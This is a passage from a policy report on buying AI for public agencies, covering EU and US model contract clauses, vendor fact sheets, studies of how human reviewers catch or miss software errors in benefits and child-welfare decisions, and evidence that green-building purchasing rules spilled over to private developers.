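The Act's main duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that buys a system in December 2026 and never changes it significantly could use it for more than three and a half years before the Act requires an override or a competent overseer. Other laws apply in the meantime, including EU data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by software.

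The amendments left Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26 unchanged, but they let the Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14, for AI in regulated products whose own safety rules give equal or better protection. They also reworded the duty on staff AI literacy, which already applies. Organisations must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

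### When a contract comes before the law

The commentary on the clauses, which the Oregon State Bar quotes, says they are "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". The postponement extended that period by at least 16 months.

A pending law helps a public buyer bargain. A supplier that will need an override for all its European customers by the end of 2027 gives up little by promising it to one city earlier, so even a small city may get the term. Postponing the law weakens the buyer's position, because the supplier can ask why it should pay for the feature so soon, but it does not release a supplier that has already signed. Once the Act applies, the contract is still useful because the buyer can enforce its own terms without waiting for a regulator.

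Because the clauses follow the Act so closely, they share its weaknesses. Sanchez-Graells points out that they adopt its disputed boundary between high-risk and other AI and its reliance on technical standards for the details. He would prefer an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards.

The Act also makes it harder to tell whether a purchasing rule has changed private markets, because it binds private employers that screen applicants, banks that score borrowers and insurers that price health cover. If one of them gets an AI system with a stop button in 2028, the Act is enough to explain it. The model clauses would be a more convincing explanation if suppliers gave private customers stop buttons well before the deadline, or for uses that the Act does not class as high-risk.

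The Act also regulates contracts between private companies. A company that provides a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model or component in it, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This requirement resembles the flow-down in GSA's clause, but it applies whether or not the supplier handles government data. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking the rule.

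*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes the public-sector clauses as an emerging reference for such agreements. A recruitment software company, for example, could use them to ask a model developer for documentation. The wording would then spread from public to private contracts, although the companies would need an agreement mainly because of the Act.

### Evidence of use

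Invitations to use the clauses are easier to find than public bodies that have signed contracts containing them. The European Commission's *Procurement of AI* page offers translations of the clauses into every EU language. Living-in.EU's *Procurement Clauses of AI* describes a plan for the Commission's research centre to build a tool for authorities to report their experience. Amsterdam remains the clearest example of a city using such terms in its own purchasing. Little public information exists on how many others followed, what suppliers refused to sign or whether any audit found an oversight feature missing.

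Some governments are working on the same problem with other instruments. The European Commission's *Public Sector Tech Watch* lists a Barcelona protocol that requires supervised and proportionate use of every algorithmic system the city promotes. The protocol covers the city's own conduct, which the model clauses do not. In March 2026, Italy's digital agency opened a consultation on guidelines for buying AI and called procurement a strategic lever for steering how public administration uses AI (AgID, 2026). Neither example shows that public bodies are using the EU clauses.

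Claims about private buyers go further but are no better documented. The Oregon State Bar's guide states that private companies are increasingly adopting the clauses as industry standards, but the law firms it quotes mostly say that companies could use them or might find them useful. Lawyers who advise on contracts also have a commercial reason to recommend new ones. *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says only that the clauses may influence procurement.

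### British guidance and Australian clauses

Britain, which is outside the EU, relies on guidance for its own departments. The ten principles in the government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 include "meaningful human control at the right stages". Under the playbook, people should validate high-risk decisions influenced by AI. The playbook covers the office that uses the system, which the EU clauses neglect, but as guidance it does not bind suppliers. Sanchez-Graells includes British regulators in his criticism of regulation by contract. British companies that sell AI in the EU will still have to follow the Act, and Trowers & Hamlins has explained the EU clauses to British lawyers.

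Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published version 2.0 of its own model clauses on 17 March 2025, less than two weeks after the EU update. The new version covers a broader range of uses. Like the European clauses, the Australian ones bind only suppliers that sign them. Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* reports that they align closely with Australian rules on privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and recommends them as a guide for companies drafting their own AI terms. If Australian companies adopted terms that went beyond those rules, the government's clauses would be a more likely cause than the European clauses would be of a similar change in Europe, because the European clauses were written ahead of a law that will bind private companies too.

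## Shared purchasing terms among American states and cities

American cities have also written model terms for buying AI. The GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023, offers public agencies a questionnaire for vendors and a standard agreement. Its founders hoped that a vendor would find it harder to refuse hundreds of governments than one. But cities acquire much of their AI without negotiating a contract, so they can't apply the terms to those purchases.

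### Why one city has little leverage

A city that wants a vendor to change its product has little leverage beyond its own business, which a national software company can usually do without. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities and heard many accounts of uncooperative vendors. Vendors declined to fill in questionnaires, citing intellectual property. Some would not disclose how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on the city's data. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that the contract allowed only five support calls.

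Cities have even less leverage after they sign. Some vendors added AI to products already under contract and did not let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others could not remove new AI features from office software they depended on.

A coalition can make a city's request harder to refuse, but the city's leverage also depends on whether its own reviewers can block a purchase, which a coalition cannot change. In one city, every AI purchase needed approval from an AI review, and the IT director rejected a purchase when the vendor told her that basic performance figures were proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

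### What the coalition pools

Vendors also hesitated to answer San José's questions about privacy and data. According to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's web page on its history, city staff found that other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023. An early coalition presentation made the argument "Together we have leverage" and cited over 100 agencies serving about 100 million people.

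The coalition had more than 150 member agencies when it published its first templates in March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a paper by Kim and Kesari (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the coalition had 900 member agencies and more than 3,000 individual members by June 2026. San José's council voted in April 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, and Macasero reports that a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for the change. Vendors can join the coalition but may not sit on its procurement committee.

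These agencies share wording, but each makes its own purchases. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to pick the items they cared about from the templates. A vendor can therefore accept a term for San José and refuse it for a small town. The shared questions still help, because a vendor can prepare one answer for everyone, and a town without AI experts at least knows what to ask.

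Cooperative purchasing goes further by pooling the bargaining itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center collected 621 state AI contracts, and Kim and Kesari found that more than four in five of them came through ValuePoint, the cooperative program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. If the state negotiating one of these contracts obtained a good override clause, dozens of other jurisdictions could get it without bargaining.

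In February 2025, the GovAI Coalition launched a platform to make buying AI easier, where agencies can find contracts to share (Andrews 2025, *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*). But Johnson and colleagues found that cities joining another government's contract often do not renegotiate it, so the hub could help spread contracts whose original buyers did not use the coalition's terms.

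### What vendors disclose

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has questions for vendors about training data, testing, errors, bias and updates. One is whether a human can overwrite the system's outputs and whether those corrections help calibrate the system later. Another is whether the customer may stay on the current model when the vendor releases a new one. A vendor could answer no to both and still complete the sheet. The sheet does not cover how much time a reviewer needs or how often reviewers catch errors.

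Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed sheets submitted by October 2025, including some that were not public. The GovAI Coalition (2025) had reported more than 50 that August, and it is unclear why the counts differ. Kuehnert and colleagues also write that hundreds of vendors use the sheet, which may include those that sent it directly to a city. By either count, the central collection is small for a coalition of this size, although vendors must now complete the sheet to join.

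Two researchers scored each sheet on a 1-to-3 transparency scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology. Of the 39 sheets, 16 got the top score on intended uses and limits, and 22 got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", which leaves it unclear who reviews what and whether the vendor or the city pays for the review.

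The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Many vendors treated the sheet as advertising because the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry. They also feared that competitors would read anything more detailed. Vendors who had built on another company's model often did not know how that company had trained it. The coalition checks sheets mainly for completeness, so an agency has to judge the answers itself.

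Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. They volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which may have made them sympathetic to this view, but the view fits the evidence. An official who reads about "mandatory human review" can ask the vendor to demonstrate it, but this helps only if the official knows to ask and the vendor wants the sale enough to agree.

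They do not report any vendor giving the same sheet to private customers. A hospital could read a published sheet but would learn little about performance from it. So far, government has mostly borrowed from industry, since the coalition adapted its sheet from documents that AI developers, including IBM, had designed for their own field.

### From a question to a duty

The coalition's other main template is a vendor agreement, which Johnson and colleagues describe as a legal addendum that a city can attach to a contract. Similar terms appear in the District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook*, which lists the coalition among its resources, and in the City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026). In that signed contract, Everett, Washington, agreed in July to pay the software company Govstream.ai $460,000 over two years. The contract's oversight term is nearly identical to the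 District's, so both probably come from the coalition's template.

| Matter | Coalition's fact sheet | District of Columbia's addendum | Everett's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human override | Vendor states whether it is possible | Vendor must provide it, and the human's decision prevails | Same |
| Performance | Vendor reports its figures | Vendor must give the buyer the means to monitor accuracy | Same |
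| Accuracy of the fact sheet | No promise | Vendor attests to it and updates the sheet at least yearly | Not among the AI requirements |
| Stopping the AI | Not covered | Vendor must stop using it on request | Same |
| Time to resolve a problem | Not covered | 10 days | 30 days |

Under the rule that the human's decision prevails, a caseworker's correction must stand even if the software processes the file again overnight. But like the European model clauses, these terms do not require anyone to review a result before it takes effect.

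The remedies are stronger than those in the European clauses. The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*, an exhibit to the contract, take precedence over the vendor's licence. Any failure to comply with them is a material breach, which normally allows the buyer to end a contract. The vendor must also offer training, which may cover how to keep a service running if the AI fails.

The District's attestation gives the fact sheet some legal force. A vendor that exaggerates on a form it has attested to in a contract risks losing the contract, not just the embarrassment it would risk with a voluntary form. Vendors might respond to that risk by writing even less.

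At least one company, Govstream, has accepted terms like these, in its contract with Everett. The coalition's 2025 summary counts fact sheets and shared contracts but not signed vendor agreements, so the acceptance rate is unknown. A large company with many other customers would probably resist more than Govstream did. *Contract clauses*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands about transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail, but an override is a modest demand by comparison.

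### AI that arrives outside formal purchasing

All these terms depend on a negotiation, but Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. Employees use free chatbots, buy cheap subscriptions with a city purchasing card, accept donated software or join another government's contract. Upgrades to software the city already has also add AI features, and the federal purchasing memorandum similarly does not cover embedded AI.

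Johnson and colleagues spoke to employees between December 2023 and June 2024 but did not count purchases, so their study cannot show what share of AI arrives by each route. They found participants through professional contacts and referrals, and their sample leaned toward large cities. Still, it covered all four major regions of the country, and they checked what employees told them against purchasing handbooks and policies. Smaller cities have fewer specialists, so they may know even less about what AI their staff use.

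Cost thresholds explain much of the gap. Cities let employees make small purchases at their own discretion because the riskiest projects used to be the expensive ones. With AI, price is a poor guide to risk. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. A caseworker could use a free chatbot to summarise a disability claim and rely on the summary as heavily as on the output of a million-dollar system. The city would have accepted the chatbot company's standard terms, with no fact sheet and no right to audit, and its purchasing office might not know the tool was in use.

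A purchasing rule, however strict, takes effect only when an official writes a solicitation or negotiates a contract. A stricter rule could even lead employees to use routes it doesn't cover, such as free tools, to avoid a longer review.

Some cities have tried to close the gap by reviewing AI separately from purchasing. Three of the seven had set up an AI review run by IT staff, which could cover free tools as well as paid ones. One city sent even donations through its central purchasing review. In another, departments could spend up to a five-figure sum with little oversight, and the IT office often learned of a purchase only afterwards. A separate review works only if employees report what they use, because a free website leaves no invoice to check. To cover free tools, a city needs rules about how its staff may use AI, whether or not it bought the tool.

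### State conditions for vendors

California's purchasing rules for generative AI come from a 2023 executive order. Like OMB's memoranda, the order binds vendors only through agencies' contracts, and a later governor can withdraw it.

The State of California's *Contract monitoring and evaluation of GenAI technology* tells contract managers to continuously check a vendor's work for errors, fabricated content, bias and "the need for human action for all decision-making processes". This phrase could mean that a person must act in every decision, or only that the manager must consider whether one should. The state must also assign an expert in generative AI to help the manager, which is more support than most rules for human reviewers provide. If the state technology department advised on a contract, any amendment triggers a new evaluation. This would catch an AI feature added by amendment, but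 perhaps not one added in a routine update.

Virginia ties an agency's own oversight more directly to the contract. The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, is the second of three documents. In the first, the agency decides whether to use AI and commits itself to testing, monitoring and oversight. In the second, it assesses the vendor's system and uses the findings to set contract requirements. The third covers how the agency will carry out its commitments.

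A statute can go further than purchasing terms because it can bind companies that sell nothing to the state. Colorado's legislature wrote its 2024 AI Act to require reasonable care from those who develop or use high-risk AI, including private businesses. The state's technology office separately assesses the state's own uses of generative AI, an internal procedure that does not affect private companies.

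### Federal attempts at pre-emption

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, mainly threatens the broader statutes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed advisers to draft legislation overriding many of them. The order barred the draft from pre-empting state governments' own procurement and use of AI.

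That exclusion protects purchasing rules only from the proposal the advisers were to write. Congress could still pass a broader law, and existing law already limits purchasing rules. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that Wisconsin could not refuse to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress already regulated. A state that requires an override in the software it buys is acting as an ordinary customer. If it refused to buy from any company that sold private insurers software without an override, it would look much more like a regulator. A rule designed to change private markets may therefore be easier to challenge than one that covers only the state's own purchases.

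### Proposals for state contracts

Kim and Kesari propose three reforms to state purchasing. First, states would use standard clauses based on the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Second, they would match the level of review to a system's risk, as San José does. Its privacy office approves low-risk systems quickly but requires an impact assessment and a fact sheet for high-risk ones. Third, states would make fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing a contract, shorten contracts, and require testing before renewal.

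The finding that most terms in state AI contracts are boilerplate comes from 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts, although the paper's summary refers to thousands of contracts. The paper also cites Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, which wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Neither the original contract nor the ten-year contract for its replacement had meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits. A right to audit the system could have helped the state catch the errors sooner, but only if the state had used that right and acted on the results.

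The proposals include human oversight among the topics for the fact sheet but not in the minimum contract clauses, which cover data, bias testing, explanations, breaches and performance. A vendor would have to describe any override its system has, but would not necessarily have to provide one. States could fix this by adding a sentence like the one in Everett's contract.

Requiring fact sheets would get more vendors to answer, but Kuehnert and colleagues' findings suggest that many would still answer vaguely. A state could set a minimum standard, such as error rates on a named test, and let vendors submit sensitive details privately. It would also have to be willing to let a contract lapse. That is difficult because the average state AI contract in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's collection lasts seven years, and by then staff may know the vendor's system better than the work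 it replaced.

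## Tests of human reviewers in public decisions

Purchasing rules in the United States, Canada and Europe rely on people to correct the software's mistakes, but rarely require anyone to test whether they can. Researchers have found, in experiments and in working government offices, that reviewers often miss errors and sometimes add new ones, though they do much better in some offices than in others.

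### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and sorted them into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, stress that a person must keep discretion over the decision. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, among them a Washington State law on face recognition.

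Green sees two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies depend on. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often detained defendants whom a risk score recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight, and the explanations that some recommended can make people trust a wrong answer more.

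The second flaw follows from the first. If an agency can point to a human reviewer, it can more easily adopt a bad system and blame the reviewer later. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the detectives.

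Green proposes requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. They would run experiments on people using the software, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will do the job. An agency could adopt the system only if staff made better decisions with it and could oversee it as intended. It would also have to publish the evidence, get approval from the public or an elected body, and track overrides afterwards. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test. An agency that buys software could make such a test a condition of acceptance.

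Many of the studies he relies on count an override as a mistake if it makes a prediction less accurate, but an official may have a good reason that the prediction leaves out. For example, a judge might release a high-risk defendant who is the only carer for a child. Such reasons cannot excuse harsher treatment of Black defendants with the same score, but counting such overrides as mistakes may make officials' judgment look worse than it is.

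Regulators have since worked on the missing definition. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), draws on case law and research to help organisations judge when a person's involvement counts as meaningful.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, before modern AI, as an irony of automation. An employer installs a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

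Later experiments, many on aircraft crews, found that automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's suggestions, produces two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of omission by overlooking an urgent claim because the software did not flag it, and an error of commission by following a recommendation to refuse a claim even though a medical letter in the file contradicts it. Green reports that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

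Experience does not reliably protect reviewers from being misled by AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were.

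People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of ignoring good advice after they have seen a system fail. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosis, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behavior, where every forecaster is often wrong. Government work includes both kinds of task. A caseworker who checks whether a claimant's documents are complete may trust the software too much, while a parole officer may trust a reoffending score too little. Training that only warns against over-reliance would not help the parole officer.

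### Job-centre clerks in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and chose from fixed answers. The program gave each answer up to eight points, and the total determined the profile. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of the unemployed were put in the profile for people thought to lack "employment potential", which excluded them from most job programs, and they could not appeal.

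The government had designed the program to advise clerks, who made the final choice. They changed fewer than 4% of the profiles.

The clerks probably did not simply agree with the program. In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called it useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). EDPS lists other reasons: clerks had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Clerks had to justify their decision only if they changed the profile the program chose.

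The clerks also had no standard for checking a profile. The law required job centres to match help to people's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the scoring to split the unemployed into groups of roughly 20%, 60% and 20%. Even a clerk who knew a great deal about a person might be unable to show that the profile was wrong.

The 4% understates the clerks' influence, however, because some adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted. In HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), the researcher Jędrzej Niklas writes that many clerks let the computer decide, others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some fitted it to what the unemployed person hoped for. An auditor who looked only at recorded overrides would have missed the last group.

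Poland's government dropped the system in 2019 after a court ruling, not because of clerks' overrides. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had campaigned against it, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had set out the use of personal data in the wrong kind of legal act.

### Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania

Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20 using public records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the program marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

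A technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. No researcher could ethically have done this on purpose in real cases of suspected abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have produced, using 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

The screeners used the program. Before the launch, they had investigated 58% of the calls that the model would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they did not always follow the program, investigating 66% of the calls it marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked only because of the fault.

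The reviewers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls that showed a mid-range score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were usually sound. When social workers visited the families with understated scores, they opened a case for more than half, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

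Green counts this study as an exception to his argument, and it is good evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work. But the screeners still investigated more than half of the families the program had wrongly marked. Staff were also well placed to catch these errors, because the fault corrupted the score's input data, often recording a family's history as zero, and the screeners could see the correct history in another system. If the model had instead given that history the wrong weight, the screeners could not have found the error by checking the records.

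### Time, information, authority and the cost of disagreeing

| Condition | Polish job centres | Allegheny County hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Excessive workloads | Time to look through the records |
| Information | Results that were hard to check against a person's situation | The call itself and the county's full records |
| Experience | Too little training, no clear guidance on overrides | Staff had learned to decide without a score |
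| Authority | Clerks had the final choice, but some managers discouraged or banned changes | Screeners decided, except on mandatory calls |
| Cost of disagreeing | A justification, and sometimes a manager's disapproval | A supervisor's approval on mandatory calls |
| Disagreement | Under 4% of all profiles | 34% of calls marked as mandatory |

In the last row, the Polish rate covers every decision, while the American rate covers only the calls with the highest predicted risk, so the two are not directly comparable. Allegheny's screeners also had to weigh information that the score left out, such as what the caller had just told them, so many of their disagreements with the score were not corrections of an error.

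Still, the comparison suggests that paperwork alone did not stop the Polish clerks from overriding the system. Getting a supervisor's approval is at least as much trouble as writing a justification, yet Allegheny's screeners got approval to override a third of the marked calls. The screeners had their own source of information and managers who expected them to use it. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human attention. It argues that the quality of oversight depends on policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology.

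De-Arteaga and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners had all learned the job before the program arrived, and that people hired later might not develop the same skill. An office's reviewers could therefore pass a test in the first year and fail the same test in the fifth, even if the software had not changed.

Performance targets can undermine human review even when reviewers have the power to intervene. Australia's Robodebt program (2016 to 2019) compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could stop them. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

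### Experiments with officials and professionals

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. To isolate automation bias, the researchers gave some participants a prediction from an algorithm and others the same kind of prediction from a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were willing to override the algorithm, which is more encouraging than the aviation research.

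In the experiments with ordinary citizens, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. People were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. This pattern did not appear in the largest experiment, which tested civil servants. They suggest that officials had become more alert to the problem after a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits. If that explanation is right, their alertness may fade as officials forget the scandal.

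Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively in *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these would catch errors that seem odd to them but miss errors they would have made themselves.

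The largest recent test comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some worked without AI, while others got recommendations from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

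A reviewer who sees one rejected woman at a time cannot tell whether the system rejects women too often, because the pattern appears only across many cases. The quality of the software therefore mattered more than the presence of a reviewer. EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, reports that the fair system reduced but did not eliminate gender bias in the final decisions. EDPS adds that participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had told them to.

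All of these experiments used scores or short recommendations. A caseworker who supervises a language model has more to check, because the model may choose the documents, summarise them and write the reasons for its recommendation. Language models can produce a plausible explanation for almost any recommendation, right or wrong. An earlier experiment with 220 clinicians, which EDPS describes, suggests that such explanations could make checking harder. The clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients with the help of a machine-learning system, and they chose significantly worse treatments when the system was wrong and gave a brief, easily understood explanation.

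### How many errors get past the reviewers

Even a good reviewer has limited time. The number of errors that get through on a given day is:

errors passed = cases × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × detection rate)

Suppose a benefits agency's software recommends decisions on 300 claims a day, and ten caseworkers each spend six hours a day reviewing them. That gives them 12 minutes per claim. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 15 errors a day. If the caseworkers catch 60% of those, they miss six. These figures are illustrative, but an agency could measure each of them.

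Now suppose the number of claims rises tenfold and the agency hires nobody. The software then makes 150 errors a day, and the agency has to choose how to use the same 60 hours of review.

| Situation | Claims reviewed | Time per claim | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 claims, all reviewed | 300 | 12 minutes | 60% | 9 | 6 |
| 3,000 claims, random tenth reviewed | 300 | 12 minutes | 60% | 9 | 141 |
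| 3,000 claims, all reviewed quickly | 3,000 | 72 seconds | 10% | 15 | 135 |
| 3,000 claims, riskiest tenth reviewed | 300 | 12 minutes | 60% | 45 | 105 |

With random checks, uncorrected errors rise more than 23-fold when claims rise tenfold. The quick review does little better, although the agency could truthfully report that a person had approved every decision. The last row shows the result if the agency can pick out a tenth of the claims that contains half of the errors. That would help considerably, but 105 people a day would still get a wrong decision.

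Caseworkers with 72 seconds per claim would have to catch 96% of the software's errors to keep the number of uncaught errors at six. Otherwise the agency would need 90 more caseworkers or much better software. If it checked only a random tenth of claims, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% for the same result.

Reviewers can also change correct answers to wrong ones, as Green warns. Of the recommendations on the original 300 claims, 285 are correct. If caseworkers wrongly change 2% of those, they create about six errors while correcting nine, so a day of review removes only about three errors. If they wrongly changed more than about 3.2%, the agency would make fewer mistakes without them.

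Better software makes this balance harder to achieve. If the error rate falls to 1%, there are only three errors to find, and reviewers who wrongly change more than about 0.6% of the correct recommendations add more errors than they fix. An agency might still want a person to decide, because some errors are much worse than others or because applicants deserve a hearing, but it should not assume that review improves accuracy.

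### Contract terms that the evidence supports

An override button lets a reviewer act, and the Polish clerks had one. An agency that wants to know whether reviewers use such a button well needs to measure the share of errors they catch. It can do this before launch with an acceptance test that contains planted errors, then keep planting errors in the reviewers' ordinary work. The vendor would have to build a tool that inserts test claims and withdraws them before anyone receives a decision. This continued testing would repeat Green's experiment for as long as the contract lasts, and it could reveal the loss of skill that worries De-Arteaga and colleagues.

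The test needs enough planted errors to be reliable. A caseworker who detects 60% of errors on average has about a one-in-six chance of catching at least eight out of ten, and so appearing much better than they are. The agency should pool results across staff and months. It should also plant both wrongful denials and wrongful awards, and count how often reviewers change correct recommendations.

The contract should also require the software to record every override, but the override rate is hard to interpret alone, because a rate of 4% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. Green mentions guidance that treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is effectively automated. But if an agency set a minimum override rate, staff could meet it by changing decisions at random. The rate becomes useful when compared with the results of the planted errors.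 If the software is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers change 1% of its recommendations, they are missing at least four errors in five. The log should also include changes staff make to the data, since some Polish clerks exercised their judgment that way, and should allow comparisons between groups of applicants, because no reviewer can see discrimination in a single case.

Two design requirements also have some support. Like Allegheny's screeners, reviewers should be able to open the original records and not only the software's summary. The software could also hide its recommendation until the reviewer has entered a preliminary view. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithmic advice, but it takes longer, so the agency has to staff for the extra time.

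A minimum staffing level is the hardest term to put into a purchasing contract because the vendor cannot hire caseworkers for the agency. But the contract can require the software to release only as many recommendations as the staff on duty can review at an agreed minimum time per claim. If the agency has ten caseworkers and has promised 12 minutes per claim, the software would release 300 claims a day and hold the rest in a visible queue. Managers could still raise the limit to clear a backlog, but only by changing a recorded setting. Given what happened with Robodebt, the agency should also avoid paying the vendor for each completed decision or setting staff targets by volume.

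Finally, someone needs the power to stop the system and stated grounds for using it. The contract could require automated recommendations to pause if reviewers' detection rate stays below an agreed level for a month, or if tests across many cases reveal discrimination. An official who isn't responsible for the backlog should decide whether to restart them. In Poland, the people who saw the program's results every day could change only one profile at a time, and their managers often did not want them to.

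## Earlier purchasing rules and their effect on private markets

A vendor that builds an audit trail for a benefits agency might include the same feature in its products for private insurers, but AI purchasing rules are too new for researchers to have measured whether this happens. Governments have been setting purchasing conditions on buildings, hiring, accessible software and cybersecurity for longer. The best evidence that such conditions affect private markets comes from California, where cities' rules for their own buildings seem to have changed what private developers built.

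### Green building rules in California

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a rating system for buildings that the US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, started in 1998. A developer registers a project, earns points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up contaminated land, and receives a certificate at one of four levels. Architects, engineers and contractors can take an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had adopted a green building policy. Most of these policies required the city's own new buildings to meet a standard, usually LEED, but placed no requirements on private developers.

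*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined whether private developers in these cities registered more LEED buildings anyway, using data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Simply comparing cities with and without policies would have been misleading, because those with policies were larger, richer and better educated, and their residents cared more about the environment. Developers there might have built greener offices without any policy.

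Simcoe and Toffel therefore sorted the cities into bands by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of residents' environmental preferences. They kept only the bands that contained cities both with and without a rule, and weighted the cities without one so that both groups had the same mix of bands. They left out California's four largest cities, which had no close match, and seven cities whose policies also bound private developers. This left 26 cities with a rule and 180 without. The two groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which Simcoe and Toffel had not used for matching.

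They also took 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one, and compared them with 291 similar cities elsewhere. The table gives the estimated increase for each year a rule was in force and, in brackets, that increase as a share of the sample average.

| Cities | Private LEED registrations | Accredited professionals |
|---|---|---|
| With a rule for public buildings | 2.1 more per year (30%) | 9.2 more per year (22%) |
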